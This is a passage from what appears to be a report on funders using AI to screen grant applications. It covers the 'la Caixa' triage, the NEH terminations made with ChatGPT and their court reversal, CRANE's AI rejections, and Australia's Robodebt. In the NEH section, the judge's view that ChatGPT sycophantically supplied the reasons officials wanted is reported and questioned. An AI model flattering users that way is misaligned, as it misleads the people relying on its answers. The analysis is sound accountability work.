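The funder can then change features that should not matter. It might take 50 flagged applications, have an editor improve the English without changing the science, and count how many are no longer flagged. This would test the evaluators' worry about applicants' mother tongues without needing scientific reviewers. A few applications might reasonably lose their flags, since clearer writing can make a method easier to judge. But if 20 of the 50 did, the system would be selecting heavily for prose style.

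The foundation's developers already do something similar to help explain the models' output. They run each section of an application through the models separately, then run the whole text with one section missing, and chart the results. In one example, the application's score rose when they removed the section on ethical and social issues. That is odd, because the competition's rules give applicants credit for analysing those issues, so leaving out even a weak section should hardly improve an application. But the result could be an artefact, since the models learned from complete applications and might react unpredictably to a text with a missing section.

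In general, tests like these show that a system is sensitive to the wrong things, but not which applicants deserved to pass. They are most useful for finding a pattern that reviewers can investigate in the original applications.

Applicants might eventually be able to run such tests themselves. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists public access to the screening algorithm among the foundation's plans, along with a project to explain its decisions better. Thousands of researchers testing their drafts would find strange behaviour much faster than the developers could, but they would also learn to write whatever gets past the models. According to the earlier paper, such gaming is a minor problem because bad proposals would still fail at peer review. If everyone did it, however, the triage would save very little work.

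### Records and rejected applicants

All of these methods depend on good records. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want the foundation to log every output, including flags that the checkers later override. Because the models change each year, each entry also has to identify the versions and thresholds in use. Recording the checkers' reasons is just as important, because an investigator who sees only that two people had no doubts about the flag can't tell whether they noticed what was unusual about the project.

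The foundation offers outside researchers the pretrained models and summary results for 2022 and 2023 on request, but it cannot share the application texts. Outsiders can therefore study the system's overall performance, but only the foundation, or someone it gives full access, can reconstruct a particular decision.

An AI tool may correctly reject an application but give a wrong reason. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose, had people check its AI screening tool. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that in 53% of cases where the tool and the human reviewers both rejected an entry, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. If "la Caixa" begins to explain its flags to applicants, it will have to audit the explanations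 separately from the decisions.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the lack of an appeal their major concern, because the checkers read superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. The foundation's 2025 rules refer applicants to their paper but allow no appeal, so appeals correct none of the wrong rejections that the two checkers miss. The foundation also rules out appeals at the eligibility stage of a separate healthcare call whose guidelines describe no AI screening of content, so the refusal is not specific to AI.

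The consequences of a rejection have also become more serious. Under the 2025 rules, applicants who failed at triage could apply again the following year. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) introduced a ban that stops the project leader and the principal investigators at partner institutions from leading an application in the next round. In a full consortium, one flag could therefore lead to bans for five researchers. The Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps the ban. Applicants with low peer-review scores face the same penalty, but at least three experts have reviewed their work in full.

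The ban also removes one way to test the system. If a rejected project returned the next year with few changes and won a grant, the foundation would have reason to doubt the earlier decision. It can still check whether any of the 76 projects rejected in 2025 were resubmitted in 2026 and how they did. For the 78 rejected in 2026, it will have to wait an extra year, unless someone else leads the new application.

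## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT and restored by a court

In spring 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants. The acting head of the agency that had awarded the grants objected to many of the cancellations, but the officials overruled him. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, by contrast, either of the two checkers can stop a rejection by raising a reasonable doubt.

The agency was the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, archives, documentaries and other work in subjects such as history and literature. The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body President Trump had set up that January. Between 1 and 3 April they terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the groups that sued, described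 this as the largest mass termination in NEH's history. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to make them.

### What ChatGPT saw and how it answered

Fox and Cavanaugh gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, they told it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly, in under 120 characters. They did not define DEI for it. CBS News reports that DOGE staff acknowledged examining no applications or underlying materials, so they presumably did not give ChatGPT any either.

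A 120-character answer has room for about 20 words, which is enough to name a grant's subject but hardly enough to explain why that subject is a reason to cancel the grant.

The question was also much broader than the policy behind it. One of Trump's executive orders told agencies to list grantees who had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, according to the plaintiffs' main brief, the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A history of segregation relates to race whether or not it advances a DEI programme. ChatGPT could therefore have answered every question correctly and still produced a list full of grants that advanced no such programme. A more accurate model would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the question and affected every grant in the same way.

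WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the officials used ChatGPT to label an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the official reason for ending certain other grants was that they were about a "Black lawyer" or a "woman writer". Truthout's *Fed Judge Rules DOGE Illegally and “Blatantly” Used DEI Terms to Cut* reports that the officials also ran keyword searches for terms including "history" and "culture". Those two words would match a large share of what a humanities agency funds.

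In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, McMahon wrote that ChatGPT may have inferred from the officials' repeated requests that they wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied reasons to satisfy them. AI researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Her explanation is plausible, but she inferred it from how poor the reasons were, and nobody appears to have tested it. An investigator could test it by giving the same model the same grant descriptions in fresh conversations and asking for reasons to keep the grant in half of them.

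ChatGPT's labels do not account for all the terminations. The plaintiffs say that the officials first selected more than 1,000 grants as DEI, then added other Biden-era grants that they thought did not fit the new administration's priorities. If so, the officials terminated up to about 400 grants without a DEI label, and correcting ChatGPT's answers would not have prevented those terminations.

### A checker without the power to overrule

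ChatGPT's role was formally advisory, since Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to terminate. They had little time to think about each one. The plaintiffs say the whole process took 22 days, which is about 64 grants a day with no days off. Neither man had a background in the humanities, grant administration or peer review.

These officials had arrived looking for grants to end, and each "yes" from ChatGPT gave them one, so automation bias is probably the wrong name for what happened.

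Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, was better placed to check the list. On the morning before the terminations began, he emailed the DOGE officials that for many of the grants there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He recommended letting these continue, but added that the decision was DOGE's. The officials rejected his recommendation, wrote the termination letters themselves and sent them from an address outside NEH's official system. This account comes from the plaintiffs, but they quote the email, and McMahon found it undisputed that DOGE, rather than anyone at NEH, had carried out the terminations. DOGE had also put McDonald's signature on the letters.

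Much of the research on human checkers concerns people who fail to notice a machine's mistakes. McDonald noticed many decisions he thought were wrong, but this made no difference because he could only make recommendations. A funder could still have truthfully reported that the head of the agency reviewed the list.

The American Historical Association directed grantees to guidance on an NEH appeal process, with sample wording. But the termination letters referred only to the agency's needs and priorities, and the sample appeals included the objection that NEH had not explained those priorities. A historian who did not know that ChatGPT had labelled her project could not argue that it had misread the description. Her appeal would also have gone to NEH, whose own head had just lost the same argument. It is unclear whether NEH restored any grants through this process.

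### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

The first public clues about the use of AI came from current and former NEH staff. Citing their accounts, the American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations alleged in their complaint, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2025), that DOGE had run AI searches focused on race, sex, immigration status and other characteristics. The Authors Guild and several individual scholars filed a separate suit on 12 May 2025, and McMahon combined the two cases.

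When grantees challenge a US agency's decision in court, the agency has to hand over the administrative record, meaning everything its decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents. None stated the criteria for choosing grants, identified who had applied them, or mentioned keyword searches or AI. A court working from that record would have seen no sign that ChatGPT was involved.

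In December 2025, McMahon ordered a much wider search that included DOGE's files, and she overruled the government's objections to officials answering questions under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. These documents and the officials' testimony revealed the keyword screening and the use of ChatGPT. The government also withheld 96 documents as legally privileged, but McMahon ordered their release by 10 February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first record as complete.

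After the disclosures showed how DOGE had made its selections, the plaintiffs amended their complaints to add the argument that it had sorted the grants by race, sex and other protected characteristics. In March, McMahon let the plaintiffs repost online the videos of Fox and Cavanaugh testifying about their methods, as Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports.

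Two groups of lawyers needed nine months and repeated court orders to find out how the officials had used a chatbot. Few rejected applicants could sustain a similar legal effort over a single grant. A funder that saved the prompt, the answer, the model version and the final decision for each grant could hand over these records in a day.

### What the court held

McMahon decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, because the important facts were not in genuine dispute. She ruled for the grantees on three grounds.

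The judge held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government ended grants over their supposed support for DEI or their association with the Biden administration. She called this "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also held that the terminations violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because officials classified projects by race, sex, religion and national origin without a rational connection to any legitimate aim.

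The remaining ground was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Courts keep such claims narrow so that people can't use them to reopen every disagreement about what a law means. McMahon thought this one easily qualified because Congress had given DOGE no role in awarding, continuing or terminating NEH grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it was no excuse. By this reasoning, a funder that rejects an application because of a model's output is as responsible for that output as if its own staff had written it. It is hard to see a good argument for the opposite rule, which would let any agency avoid constitutional limits by consulting a chatbot first. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the government has appealed.

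Most of the case would have come out the same way without AI.

| Ground | Would it hold if people had sorted the grants by hand? | What ChatGPT contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | Yes | Nothing |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Yes | Labels used to pick grants, and a defence that failed |
| Equal protection | Yes, if people had sorted by the same characteristics | Written reasons that named those characteristics |

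ChatGPT had a greater effect on the scale of the terminations and on the evidence. It helped two people with no relevant experience produce written reasons for cancelling a very large number of grants in three weeks. Officials skimming a printed list might have made the same choices and left much less evidence for a judge.

The judgment therefore leaves open most of what a funder would want to know about using AI lawfully, including how accurate a model has to be and how carefully a person must check its answers. The plaintiffs had made a claim that could have raised those questions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Act requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. Asking ChatGPT for 20 words on a project when nobody had opened the application would be a good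 test of that standard. McMahon left the claim undecided because it was uncertain whether her court could hear it.

### Which court can restore a grant

In the United States, a grantee with a valid challenge to a termination can still file it in the wrong court. A law called the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can order the government to pay money it owes, but generally cannot order an agency to undo a decision. District courts such as McMahon's can. The government argued that the whole case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims because a dispute over a terminated grant is a contract dispute.

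McMahon applied a test that an appeals court set out in 1982. Under that test, a claim belongs in the Court of Federal Claims only if the claimed right comes from a contract and the plaintiff wants a contract remedy. The grantees relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's power, and they asked her to set aside the terminations, not to award damages. They might receive money if they won, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that this alone does not turn such a case into a claim for money.

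She also pointed out that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear claims under the First Amendment or the equal protection guarantee. If every grant dispute had to go there, no court could decide whether the terminations were constitutional.

Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 made grant cancellations harder to challenge. In *Department of Education v. California*, a district judge had ordered the government to pay overdue grant money and to keep paying as more came due. The Supreme Court suspended that order because it appeared to enforce a contract.

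In August 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on a request to suspend two rulings in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. A district judge had set aside both the internal guidance that NIH used to choose grants for termination and the terminations themselves. Four justices would have left both rulings in force and four would have suspended both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, which left the ruling on the guidance in force and suspended the ruling on the terminations. She thought a district court could probably review the guidance but probably not the terminations. Grantees might therefore have to go to two courts, one after the other, to get complete relief.

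| What a grantee asks for | Where the claim can probably go |
|---|---|
| Cancel a termination that was unconstitutional or beyond the official's powers | District court, according to McMahon; the government disputes this |
| Cancel unlawful guidance for choosing grants | District court, according to Barrett |
| Cancel a termination because it was arbitrary | Probably not a district court, after the August 2025 order |
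| Pay money due under the grant | Court of Federal Claims |

Another law bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit over substantially the same facts is pending in another court. A grantee who wants the termination of her grant declared unlawful and also wants the overdue money may therefore have to finish one case before starting the other.

McMahon treated Barrett's opinion as controlling and read it as covering only claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Several other district judges have also kept constitutional challenges to grant terminations in their courts. But the Supreme Court acted without full argument, and lower courts are still working out what its orders mean. In 2026 a federal appeals court held that a district judge who had ordered immediate access to grantees' funds lacked jurisdiction over their claims under the Act. McMahon's ruling that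 she had jurisdiction is probably the government's best target on appeal. She gave it some protection by declining to order payment, but this meant grantees would wait longer for their money.

Under these rules, a mistaken cancellation caused by an AI system could be harder to reverse in court than a deliberate and unlawful purge of grants. Suppose an agency with full authority over the chemist's grant cancels it because software has mistaken her work on transition states, a standard topic in chemistry, for a project about gender transition. If nobody meant to punish a viewpoint and the right official signed the letter, she has no obvious constitutional claim. Her best argument is that the decision was arbitrary, but a district court may now refuse to hear it. The Court of Federal Claims might award her money if the grant's terms entitled her to it, but it could not order the agency to reinstate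 the grant.

### After the judgment

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters and barred it from enforcing them or giving the money to anyone else. She had certified the scholars' suit as a class action, so the ruling covered grantees who had never sued.

NEH began offering reinstatement in June, but grantees had to ask for it. NEH's *Reinstatement FAQs* (2026) asks for a form within 30 days of the offer, though grantees can submit it until 30 November without requesting an extension. If a grantee does not respond by then, NEH may close the award and treat 4 April 2025 as its last day. NEH can also deny reinstatement after reviewing the form, although it promises to work with grantees on any problems first.

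The government appealed on 6 July, after NEH had started making these offers. The Clearinghouse's record of the case, last updated on 27 August, contains no order suspending the judgment and no decision by the appeals court. Rehiring staff this autumn is risky for a university because a higher court could still uphold the grant terminations.

It is also unclear how many grantees have received any money. NEH's *Restarting Your Project* (2026) explains how to request a payment once an award is active again. In August, McMahon told the government to hold back 2.5% of payments to the class, instead of the 15% the plaintiffs' lawyers had requested, in case the lawyers win fees from that money. The terminated grants averaged roughly $70,000, so the government would hold back about $1,750 from a typical grantee instead of $10,500.

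### What a remedy can repair after 13 months

The court restored the grantees' legal right to their awards without taking an award from anyone else. This was possible because an order of 25 July 2025 had stopped NEH from awarding the funds to others while the case continued. The plaintiffs had feared that the agency wanted the money for a planned sculpture garden of American heroes. Without the order, the money might have been gone by the time McMahon found the terminations unlawful.

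McMahon suspended the terminations in the same July order but did not direct NEH to pay grantees. According to the Authors Guild, the agency refused to release more funds while the lawsuit was pending. For the more than nine months between that order and the final judgment, grantees had to finance their projects some other way or stop work.

Truthout reports that the cuts forced some organisations to close. The harms McMahon lists include interrupted research and publication, cancelled public programmes, and the chilling effect on other scholars of knowing that the government had cut grants based on viewpoint. A later payment can cover some of the cost of an interrupted project, but it cannot bring back an assistant who has taken another job or the audience for an exhibition timed to an anniversary that has passed.

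NEH automatically extends each reinstated award, which gives projects some of their time back but may not be enough. John (2026) asked on a forum for research administrators, in a post titled *NEH Reinstatements*, how others were handling grants that would run beyond the approved extension.

The reinstatement form may exclude the grantees whom the terminations hurt most. NEH's *Reinstatement Assurances Form Instructions* (2026) require grantees to answer based on their current capacity to complete the project. This is sensible, since NEH shouldn't pay for work that nobody can do. A large university that covered its researchers' salaries for a year can easily say yes. But a small museum that dismissed its staff because the grant ended may have to say no, and it would then lose the award permanently because of the government's unlawful termination.

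Grantees who finished their projects anyway are in a better position, because those who kept records can ask for reinstatement to claim allowable costs from the period when the grant was cancelled. This mainly helps people who had other money. A funder could reduce the unfairness by letting grantees who have lost staff revise their plans, or by paying the reasonable cost of restarting.

How soon NEH grantees got relief depended partly on which lawsuit they belonged to. The July order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) notes that, in other lawsuits, a California court reinstated some grants to LGBTQ-affiliated organisations on 9 June 2025, about ten weeks after the terminations, and another order covered some University of California researchers two weeks later. The class action took longer to produce a final result, but it covered everyone, including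 grantees who had never hired a lawyer and might not have known that ChatGPT had anything to do with their grants.

The easiest chance to correct the decisions came before any letter went out, when McDonald objected in a single email. McMahon's ruling took 13 months and ran to 143 pages. If McDonald's recommendation had been binding, many of the grants would have continued without interruption. The grants he was willing to give up would still have been lost, and his judgement may also have had faults.

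## Rejected applicants and AI: disputes of 2026

Four cases reported in 2026 involve the cybersecurity network CRANE, a Croatian foundation and two US agencies. The NEH grantees waited 13 months for a court to restore their awards. CRANE's AI triage rejected half the applications in its call, and within ten days of the first press report the network promised a new review. Most of the evidence comes from news accounts of single cases, and the press tends to pick unusual ones, so these cases can't show how often AI wrongly rejects applications. They are more useful for comparing how people found out about the problem and who could act on it.

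### CRANE's call for proposals

Oxford's computer science department leads CRANE (the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment) with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. CRANE names five professors at different universities as accountable for it. The network passes on some of its grant in smaller awards, so academics, not UKRI staff, ran this competition.

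On 15 June, CRANE (2026) published a call for proposals offering up to about £580,000 in total, enough for 11 grants at the maximum of £50,000. Projects could last nine months, and each member could lead only one proposal. This was the main call in the first of three phases over five years, so a member whose proposal was rejected might wait more than a year for the next one.

The deadline was 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the outcome by 11 September. That left six weeks, most of them in August, to collect reviews and hold a panel meeting. CRANE had asked for short expressions of interest by 13 July to speed up the review, so it knew roughly how many proposals to expect.

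In the document for its call *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, CRANE told applicants on page eight that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that award panel members would make the final ranking decisions. The document gave an email address for questions but no way to appeal. The call's web page listed the topics, money and dates but did not mention AI in assessment.

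Times Higher Education reported on 25 September that AI had rejected half the proposals in CRANE's call before any person read them, to the dismay of academics. The call's research topics included how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control over AI, so CRANE had invited proposals from some of the people best able to criticise this use of AI.

### Whether the triage broke CRANE's own rules

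CRANE could argue that it had warned everyone. "Initial assessment" might well include sorting, and a panel can make the final ranking decisions even if it ranks only the remaining proposals.

But according to the call document, reviewers drawn from the membership would assess each proposal, and the panel would then rank the applications and identify any that were not fundable. The document mentions no stage at which an eligible proposal could fail before the panel considered it. A reviewer also cannot be accountable when nobody wrote the review. The applicants seem to have the better argument.

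If they are right, every AI rejection was wrong, even those of hopeless proposals, because CRANE broke the rules of its own competition. An applicant would not have to prove that her project deserved money. CRANE kept discretion over final funding decisions, which would defeat most claims to an award, but discretion over funding is different from discretion to skip the review it had described.

A human check would probably have been practical. The longest proposals could run to 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. If the AI system had rejected 50 proposals (a hypothetical figure), one person could have read them all in at most about 17 hours. A quick reading can't replace a review, as the "la Caixa" trial showed, but it would have given someone a chance to notice an obvious mistake.

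The case was awkward for UKRI because a network spending its money was using AI to reject live applications. Earlier in September, UKRI had announced its own plans for faster assessment, and its chief executive, Ian Chapman, had promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". UKRI intended to start with a retrospective trial, running AI on past applications and comparing its conclusions with people's decisions.

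UKRI's rules on the misuse of generative AI would not have helped much here. Under *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI can reject a person's application or ban them from applying after a finding of research misconduct. These are penalties, so a rejected applicant who proved misconduct by somebody else would not necessarily get a new review.

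Neither CRANE nor UKRI appears to have published its own account of which model CRANE used, what instructions the model received, or whether anyone had tested it on earlier proposals. The information should still exist, since CRANE promised to keep a record of its decision-making until about March 2030.

### Redoing the review

By 5 October, CRANE had committed to redoing the review and reassessing all the applications, Times Higher Education reported. Including the half that had survived triage makes sense because all the proposals compete for the same money. But if CRANE had already told the original winners the result, some might lose a grant they had begun to plan around. CRANE could avoid this by honouring those awards and finding extra money for the new winners. Its total budget is about ten times the call's, so a few late awards should be possible if later phases can spare the funds.

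Time was a tighter constraint. Another six-week review starting on 5 October would have finished on 16 November. CRANE wanted projects to end by June 2027, but a nine-month project starting in December would have run until the end of August. CRANE would have had to extend the deadline or ask applicants to do less because of a delay they had not caused.

The outcome is still unknown. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call only as closed and did not mention a reassessment, though it did include news of the projects funded through a summer workshop that CRANE had helped run.

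CRANE should publish the result even if it is embarrassing, because funders rarely pay for a full human review of everything an AI system rejected. Suppose the new panel funds 12 projects. If the AI system had done no better than a coin toss, about six of the 12 should come from the half it rejected, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 4,000. Finding none would be good evidence that the system could at least identify weak proposals.

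If only one or two proposals from the rejected half win, the result would be harder to interpret, because a second panel often disagrees with the first even when no AI is involved. If CRANE's panel met in September as planned, it turned down some of the proposals that passed triage, and CRANE can compare how often those succeed at the second attempt with how often the AI's rejections do. The panel's rejections should do better, because the AI judged them to be stronger. If the AI's rejections win just as often, the triage probably removed many proposals that deserved a reading.

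This comparison works only if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI system rejected. Applicants would also have to resubmit the same text, since a rewritten proposal might win because of the changes.

### Reviews fitted to a score in Croatia

According to Srednja.hr, the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation found reasonable suspicion that AI tools had helped to write reviews, and that the text had been fitted to a score fixed in advance. The committee's three members, two researchers from the Ruđer Bošković Institute and a legal scholar from Split, met in early September to consider complaints about two competitions with a total of 613 applications. The grants were worth €60,000 to €200,000 over three years.

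If so, a person may still have chosen the score while AI supplied the reasons for it. In that case, an applicant could refute every criticism on appeal without affecting the score, because the score was not based on them. A procedural complaint would be more promising, since the committee considered this use of AI impermissible, but she would need evidence of how the evaluator had worked.

The committee only suspected that some reviews involved AI. It also found skimpy justifications and evaluators who contradicted themselves, though less often than before, but hurried reviewers can make both mistakes without AI. The committee thought the foundation barely had the capacity to evaluate so many applications. Srednja.hr did not report how many reviews were suspect or how the members recognised them.

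Even so, the committee was better placed than any single applicant to notice repeated phrases, because it could read many disputed reviews side by side. A phrase that looks ordinary in one review may look odd when it appears in five.

Most of the committee's recommendations were for future rounds. It wanted panels to read the reviews more carefully. It also wanted the foundation to order an additional review when evaluators still disagreed sharply after formally trying to reconcile their scores. In some cases, average scores had still differed by six points or more. The committee also wanted the foundation to tell applicants how the attempt to reconcile scores had ended.

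An additional review would also be a sensible response to suspected AI use, because the foundation could order one without proving what the first evaluator had done. The new expert should not see the old score. But experts are scarce, and if the foundation now uses three evaluators per project, the committee's suggestion of four could have added up to 613 reviews this year. The committee therefore also proposed larger and longer projects, to reduce the number of applications. Srednja.hr does not report any new review for the applicants whose evaluations raised the suspicion.

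### Fellowship applications that NSF returned unread

In the United States, applicants to NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which gives students three years of financial support, suspected automated screening but could not show that it had been used. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that NSF returned applications from at least dozens of people without review and told them by email that their research was not in an eligible field.

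Many of the projects seemed to fit the published list of fields, which included life sciences, chemistry and psychology. One applicant had chosen a category from the menu in NSF's form. Karolina Heyduk, a biologist at the University of Connecticut, did not know why NSF had turned away her student's proposal on photosynthesis in bromeliads, the plant family that includes pineapples.

Some applicants asked their advisers to check the application and then appealed. NSF replied that it had "thoroughly screened" the application and would give it "no further consideration". In the passages Eos quotes, NSF does not explain whether people or software did the screening, or what exactly made the project ineligible.

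On Reddit, applicants wondered whether software had rejected them for using words that the Trump administration discouraged. One had written "underrepresented" when naming a programme that had accepted them. Others, who studied rats, suspected "ethanol", and someone working on bears worried about "black". The applicants were guessing, as they had been given almost no information. Staff may have read the eligibility rules narrowly or looked for the same words manually.

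NSF could test part of the theory with its own files. Suppose it had returned 30% of the neuroscience applications that mentioned ethanol and 5% of those that did not. The gap would suggest that the word, or the kind of research that uses it, mattered, but it would not show that software was responsible. An investigator would need NSF's screening instructions and records to show that. Applicants can't make the comparison by pooling their stories online, because people whose applications weren't returned have little reason to join in.

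If a project was in an eligible field, NSF was wrong to return it, and the student had a good complaint without needing to prove that AI was involved. A useful appeal would have required a person to read the proposal and name the rule it failed.

After appeals were refused, a group of scientists wrote a template letter for students to send to their representatives in Congress. The letter asked the representatives to press NSF for a quick remedy because the review panels were about to meet. NSF could easily have put a wrongly returned application back with the others before then, but Eos does not report that it did so for anyone.

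### Background checks at the Transportation Department

Nobody is known to have challenged the US Department of Transportation's AI checks on researchers, perhaps because few people knew about them. Neil Chaudhry, the department's senior adviser for AI, described the tools at a conference in Washington on 14 October. They check whether lead researchers on shortlisted proposals have links to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership or Russian oligarchs, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a report by the trade publication Nextgov/FCW.

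Some of these connections run through several layers of investors. Chaudhry gave the example of a start-up whose Silicon Valley investor takes money from a fund in the Middle East or Malaysia, which in turn belongs to a Chinese bank. If a tool identified each of those three links correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole chain right 86% of the time.

False alarms could also outnumber real cases. Suppose two of 200 shortlisted researchers have links that should worry the department. A tool that finds both but wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about six flags, four of them mistaken. Those four researchers could probably clear up the matter quickly if the department asked, but otherwise they may never learn there was a concern.

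Chaudhry said the department did not want to go on "a fishing expedition" and did not identify people by skin colour or nationality. Funders have a legitimate reason to check for hidden foreign money, and other US agencies have automated parts of the work. But Chaudhry did not name the model or the supplier, or say how many grants the department had checked.

The department did not respond to Nextgov/FCW's questions before publication. The tool may be missing from the public inventory of AI uses for an innocent reason, such as having come into use after the department compiled the list. Either way, a researcher who searched the inventory's categories would not find it.

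### How the cases came to light and who could act

| Case | Role of AI | How it came to light | Who could change the decision | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | Rejected half the proposals with no human reading | Press report on 25 September | CRANE | Promise to reassess every application by 5 October |
| Croatian Science Foundation | Suspected of helping evaluators write reviews | Appeals committee reading complaints in early September | The foundation | Recommendations for later rounds |
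| NSF fellowships | Suspected of screening; not shown | Rejected applicants comparing notes | NSF | Appeals refused |
| Transportation Department | Checked the backgrounds of shortlisted researchers | Official's talk on 14 October | The department | No known challenge |

CRANE promised a new review much sooner than a formal appeal would have produced a result, which can take 120 days at Research Ireland. This comparison doesn't include how long applicants then waited for a decision. CRANE's academics could decide to repeat the review without asking a court or waiting for each applicant to complain, and they had reason to act quickly because they depended on the goodwill of the researchers they had upset.

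However, publicity is an unreliable way to correct errors. CRANE's triage was newsworthy because it affected half the applicants at once and no person had read their work. If an AI system had wrongly rejected three proposals out of 100 after a cursory human check, a journalist would probably not have written about it. The NSF applicants also got press attention, but their applications apparently stayed rejected.

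The Croatian committee found its problem through its ordinary work, without a leak or a newspaper report, which is more encouraging. But it saw only the reviews that someone had complained about.

### Telling applicants in advance

Undisclosed AI use is hard to measure, but a survey of 1,600 academics by the publisher Frontiers gives some idea of its scale in journal reviewing. According to NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*, 53% of reviewers had used AI in their work, while 75% of researchers could not tell whether journals used it. Journals have different rules from funders, so the figures for grant reviewing may be quite different.

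The Government of Canada's *Updated Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* bans reviewers from using online AI tools. Bans like this give an applicant a clear rule to cite, but she still has to find out that a reviewer broke it.

A funder that uses AI can tell applicants so. In *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, the US health research agency ARPA-H explains that language models will organise and summarise submissions to one of its programmes, and that human experts will remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions. This is much more informative than CRANE's warning about "initial assessment". An applicant whose proposal ARPA-H rejected without human evaluation would know that the agency had not followed its stated process.

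According to Salmon, UKRI's funding calls are to state from the start whether UKRI will limit the number of applications. The calls could also state whether AI will assess applications and whether an application can fail before a person reads it.

Funders have reasons to keep some details private. For example, applicants may tailor their proposals to the model, and a security check is less useful once its targets know how to pass it. Neither reason justifies hiding that the system exists or what it can do to an application. The Transportation Department could list its tool without publishing the search terms. A funder should also repeat the information in the rejection letter, since few rejected applicants will go back to the call document.

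## What automated decisions elsewhere in government show

Telling people that a computer decided their case gives them something to challenge, but a successful challenge may change only that one decision. Other parts of government have more experience with automated decisions than research funders do. The best-known examples are Australia's Robodebt welfare debts, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and England's 2020 exam grades. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the English exams regulator used a statistical model, so none of them used the kind of AI that funders are now testing. But in all three, a computer decided many people's cases without an official looking at them individually.

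### Robodebt: successful appeals and an unchanged method

The Australian government used Robodebt, the welfare-debt system that Lyons and colleagues mention, from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The system therefore often divided a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

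Averaging income over the year goes wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The system would spread her earnings evenly across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, treat A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits, and request repayment. She would then have to find old payslips or bank statements to prove otherwise.

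Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. People with debts later took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviews federal decisions, and some won. Terry Carney, a professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times and testified that he then lost his post, according to The New Daily (2024). In 2017 the tribunal found that the government could not legally enforce debts of this kind.

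The method survived because the rulings were not public. Someone who had won her case had no reason to appeal, so it was up to the government to take the ruling to the tribunal's second tier, where it would have become public. The government instead gave way in each case, which let it keep using the method in all the others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined why the tribunal and other checks had failed to stop the scheme. It found, in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued to average incomes.

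Even officials who handled appeals could miss the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

A court case ended the practice. Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts, sued in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid. It stopped relying on averaging alone and in 2020 promised to repay hundreds of thousands of people. By then, more than two years had passed since the tribunal's rulings.

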